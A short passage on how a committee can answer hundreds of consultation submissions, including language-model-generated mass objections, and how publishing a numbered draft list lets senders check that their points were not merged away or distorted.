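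Answering the submissions is manageable after some filtering. If the 538 submissions in the worked example contained 100 distinct points and each answer took 150 words, the reply would run to 15,000 words, about the length of a long chapter in a committee report. A campaign could try to overload the process by using a language model to produce hundreds of slightly different objections. The committee can fully answer only the points that would change a recommendation if true, and list the others without comment.

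Whoever writes the list can still hide a concern by merging it with a weaker one, and a machine summary can do the same when it groups answers by theme. Printing the submission numbers beside each point lets senders look for their own. If the committee publishes a draft of the list and allows two weeks for corrections, senders can object to missing or distorted points before members vote on the report.
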